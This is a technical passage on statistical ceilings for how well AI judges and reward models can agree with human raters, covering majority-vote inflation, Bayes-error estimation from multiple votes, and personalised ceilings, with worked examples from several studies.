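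These figures contain no information beyond the agreement rate if each pair has two or three votes, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. With two votes, both raters match the majority if they agree. If they disagree, the paper gives half credit. The average is A + (1−A)/2, or

(1 + A)/2.

With three forced-choice votes, everyone matches the majority on a unanimous pair and two thirds do on a split pair. Three raters are unanimous on a share (3A − 1)/2 of pairs, and the average again comes to (1 + A)/2. The formula reproduces all four published values to within rounding:

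| MT-Bench votes | Agreement between two raters | (1 + A)/2 | Published agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, with ties | 63% | 81.5% | 81% |
| Second turn, with ties | 67% | 83.5% | 83% |
| First turn, without ties | 81% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Second turn, without ties | 82% | 91% | 91% |

The majority figure, (1 + A)/2, is a valid upper bound on the votes already collected, but a judge can't be expected to reach it with new raters. If x = √((A − ½)/2), the accuracy ceiling is at most ½ + x, while the majority figure equals ¾ + x², which is higher by (½ − x)². The difference is about one point at 81% agreement and six points at 63%. If every pair were an exact tie, the majority figure would be 75%, although no judge could match more than half of new votes.

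Majorities can make a judge look better in another way. On a pair where 80% of raters prefer the same response, a judge that picks it matches a single rater 80% of the time but matches the majority of three raters about 90% of the time. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison for a judge that scored items on an ordered scale. The judge gave the same score as the consensus of four annotators 67.9% of the time, while two annotators gave the same score only 57.6% of the time. Its weighted kappa was 0.729 with the consensus but 0.532 to 0.581 with the individual annotators, whose average kappa with each other was 0.531. The judge therefore agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, or slightly better. This fits the paper's conclusion that a fifth human wouldn't be more reliable, even without the higher consensus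 figure.

### A judge above the ceiling

Raters in a study by Fan and colleagues compared slides rebuilt from scientific figures, and the study's judge seemed to exceed the limit. It matched 72.4% of the 2,990 votes that named a winner. On the 154 pairs with several raters, people agreed with each other only 59.1% of the time, which implies a ceiling of at most 71.3%.

Sampling error could explain this. With 154 pairs, the 95% interval for human agreement runs from about 51% to 67%, so the top of the ceiling's range could be from 58% to 79%. A judge can reach 72.4% only if human raters agree at least 60.0% of the time, and two more matches would have brought them to that threshold.

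The judge matched people more often when its scores for the two slides were further apart, which allows a stricter test. Applying m² + (1−m)² to each of the four margin groups and averaging the results gives a minimum human agreement of 64.0%. Using scores averaged over three runs gives a minimum of 66.6%, just inside the interval. Chance alone is therefore a possible explanation, but a weak one. The 154 pairs may also have been closer to tied than the rest.

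Ties offer another explanation. Thirty percent of all votes in the study were ties, and the researchers don't say whether the 59.1% includes them. The figure fits 91 matches out of all 154 pairs, ties included, but some smaller numbers of pairs would give the same percentage.

Suppose the 59.1% does include ties, and that a second rater confirms a tie half the time. Both raters then call a tie on 15% of pairs, only one does on 30%, and both name a winner on the remaining 55%. To reach 59.1% agreement overall, they must pick the same winner on 44.1% of all pairs, which is 80% of the pairs where both name one. The ceiling for those pairs is then at least 80%, and the judge's 72.4% is below human agreement.

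When Fan and colleagues let the judge declare ties for small margins, it gave the same answer as a rater only 51% to 53% of the time. This is lower than the 59.1% agreement between people, so their claim that the judge agrees with people more often than people agree with each other is supported only if the 59.1% leaves out ties.

### Estimating the ceiling from several votes

A single agreement rate gives only a range for the ceiling, and choosing one value within that range requires an assumption. *TripScore* (2025), a project on AI travel planning, assumes that annotators are equally likely to make a mistake on every item. Its annotators had three possible answers and agreed 71.7% of the time, which under this assumption implies a "human reliability ceiling" of 83.9%. As with two answers, equal noise on every item gives the highest ceiling compatible with that agreement rate.

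As a check, *TripScore* predicts how often three annotators all agree on an item, and the prediction is close to the observed 59.0%. But a very different dataset would pass the same check. If annotators were unanimous on 48% of items, split evenly between two answers on 39%, and split evenly among all three on 13%, the two agreement figures would be the same, and the ceiling would be 71.7%. The model in the study matched annotators 60.3% of the time, which is 84% of that ceiling and 72% of the higher one.

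More votes per pair give better estimates. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the lowest possible error rate, which is the average of min(p, 1−p), by averaging the minority's share of the votes. This requires neither a trained model nor access to the items. One minus this average estimates the accuracy ceiling.

With few votes, the estimate is too high, because chance makes the observed majority larger than the real one:

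| Real majority | Estimated ceiling, 3 votes per pair | 10 votes | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 56% |
| 60% | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| 70% | 79% | 71% | 70% |
| 90% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

With two or three votes and an agreement rate of A, this estimate is exactly (1 + A)/2, the same as the majority figure for MT-Bench. At 73% agreement, the estimate is 86.5%, whether the real ceiling is 73% or 84%.

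Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that the error always has this direction on average. They also show that with m votes, a pair contributes an error of at most p(1−p)/(m|2p−1|), which is about one point for p = 0.9 and ten votes. This expression becomes very large close to an even split, where a weaker bound applies that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. For a set of 10,000 images with about 50 votes each, nearly all of them easy to classify, the new bound on the total error is 0.28 points, compared with 56 points in the earlier paper. Preference datasets with many near-tied pairs would need far more votes for the same accuracy.

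The bias comes from using the same votes to find the majority and to measure its size. Ishida and colleagues show that it disappears if we already know which side has the majority. A team without that knowledge can compare each rater with the majority of the others. This gives an estimate that is too low, because the others sometimes pick the wrong side, so the two methods together bracket the ceiling. With five votes per pair and 73% agreement, the results are:

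| Dataset | Each rater against the others' majority | Real ceiling | Majority share of all five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair has p = 0.84 | 79% | 84% | 85% |
| 46% unanimous pairs, 54% exact ties | 73% | 73% | 83% |

Three votes per pair are too few for this, because comparing one rater with the other two, and giving half credit when those two disagree, only reproduces the agreement rate.

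Calibrated reward models also produce estimates of the ceiling that are too low. Ushio and colleagues prove that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give an estimate of the lowest possible error that is far from the true value. For example, a model that has learned nothing and always predicts 0.5 implies a ceiling of 50%, however clear the pairs are. In general, the ceiling implied by a calibrated model equals the model's own accuracy.

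Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows how much the estimated ceiling can depend on the method. The data are short texts that people labelled by emotion, with about 3.4 annotators per text. With seven categories, estimates of the lowest possible error against a single annotator ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, which puts the ceiling between 61% and 74%. The estimates implied that between 38% and 103% of one classifier's error was unavoidable. The 103% figure is impossible, because it would mean that the classifier had beaten the ceiling. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

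### Whose votes the ceiling covers

A ceiling applies to votes from the same pool of raters under the same conditions. Ishida and colleagues found an image classifier whose error was lower than their estimate of the minimum, which should be impossible. They first suspected overfitting to the test images, but the error was also below the estimate on a new set of images.

The more likely cause was a difference between two sets of labels. The original labels came from searches for full-size pictures, and people then removed the mistakes. The ceiling was calculated from the votes of people who saw only tiny, blurred versions and were less sure what they showed. When the researchers tested the classifier against these votes, its error was equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it. Similarly, a ceiling calculated from crowdworkers' votes doesn't limit how well a reward model can predict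 experts' votes.

The ceiling also assumes one prediction per pair for everyone. A model that is given the rater's identity can do better on divided pairs, because it can predict a different choice for each person. Its ceiling is the average of max(pᵢ, 1−pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that rater i picks the first response. The same derivation applies with R, the rate at which raters repeat their own answers, in place of A, so the ceiling for a personalised model lies between R and ½ + √((R − ½)/2). If different raters agree 70% of the time and individuals repeat their own answers 80% of the time, the ceiling is between 70% and 82% for a general model and between 80% and 89% for a personalised one.

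*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allows a rough comparison with this second limit, since its participants judged answers to their own questions. When asked again after three days, they repeated 73.9% of their "much better" votes, which implies a ceiling between 74% and 85%. The reward model predicted such votes with 72.8% accuracy, so it may be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the ceiling. Even that range is uncertain, because only 46 votes were retested.
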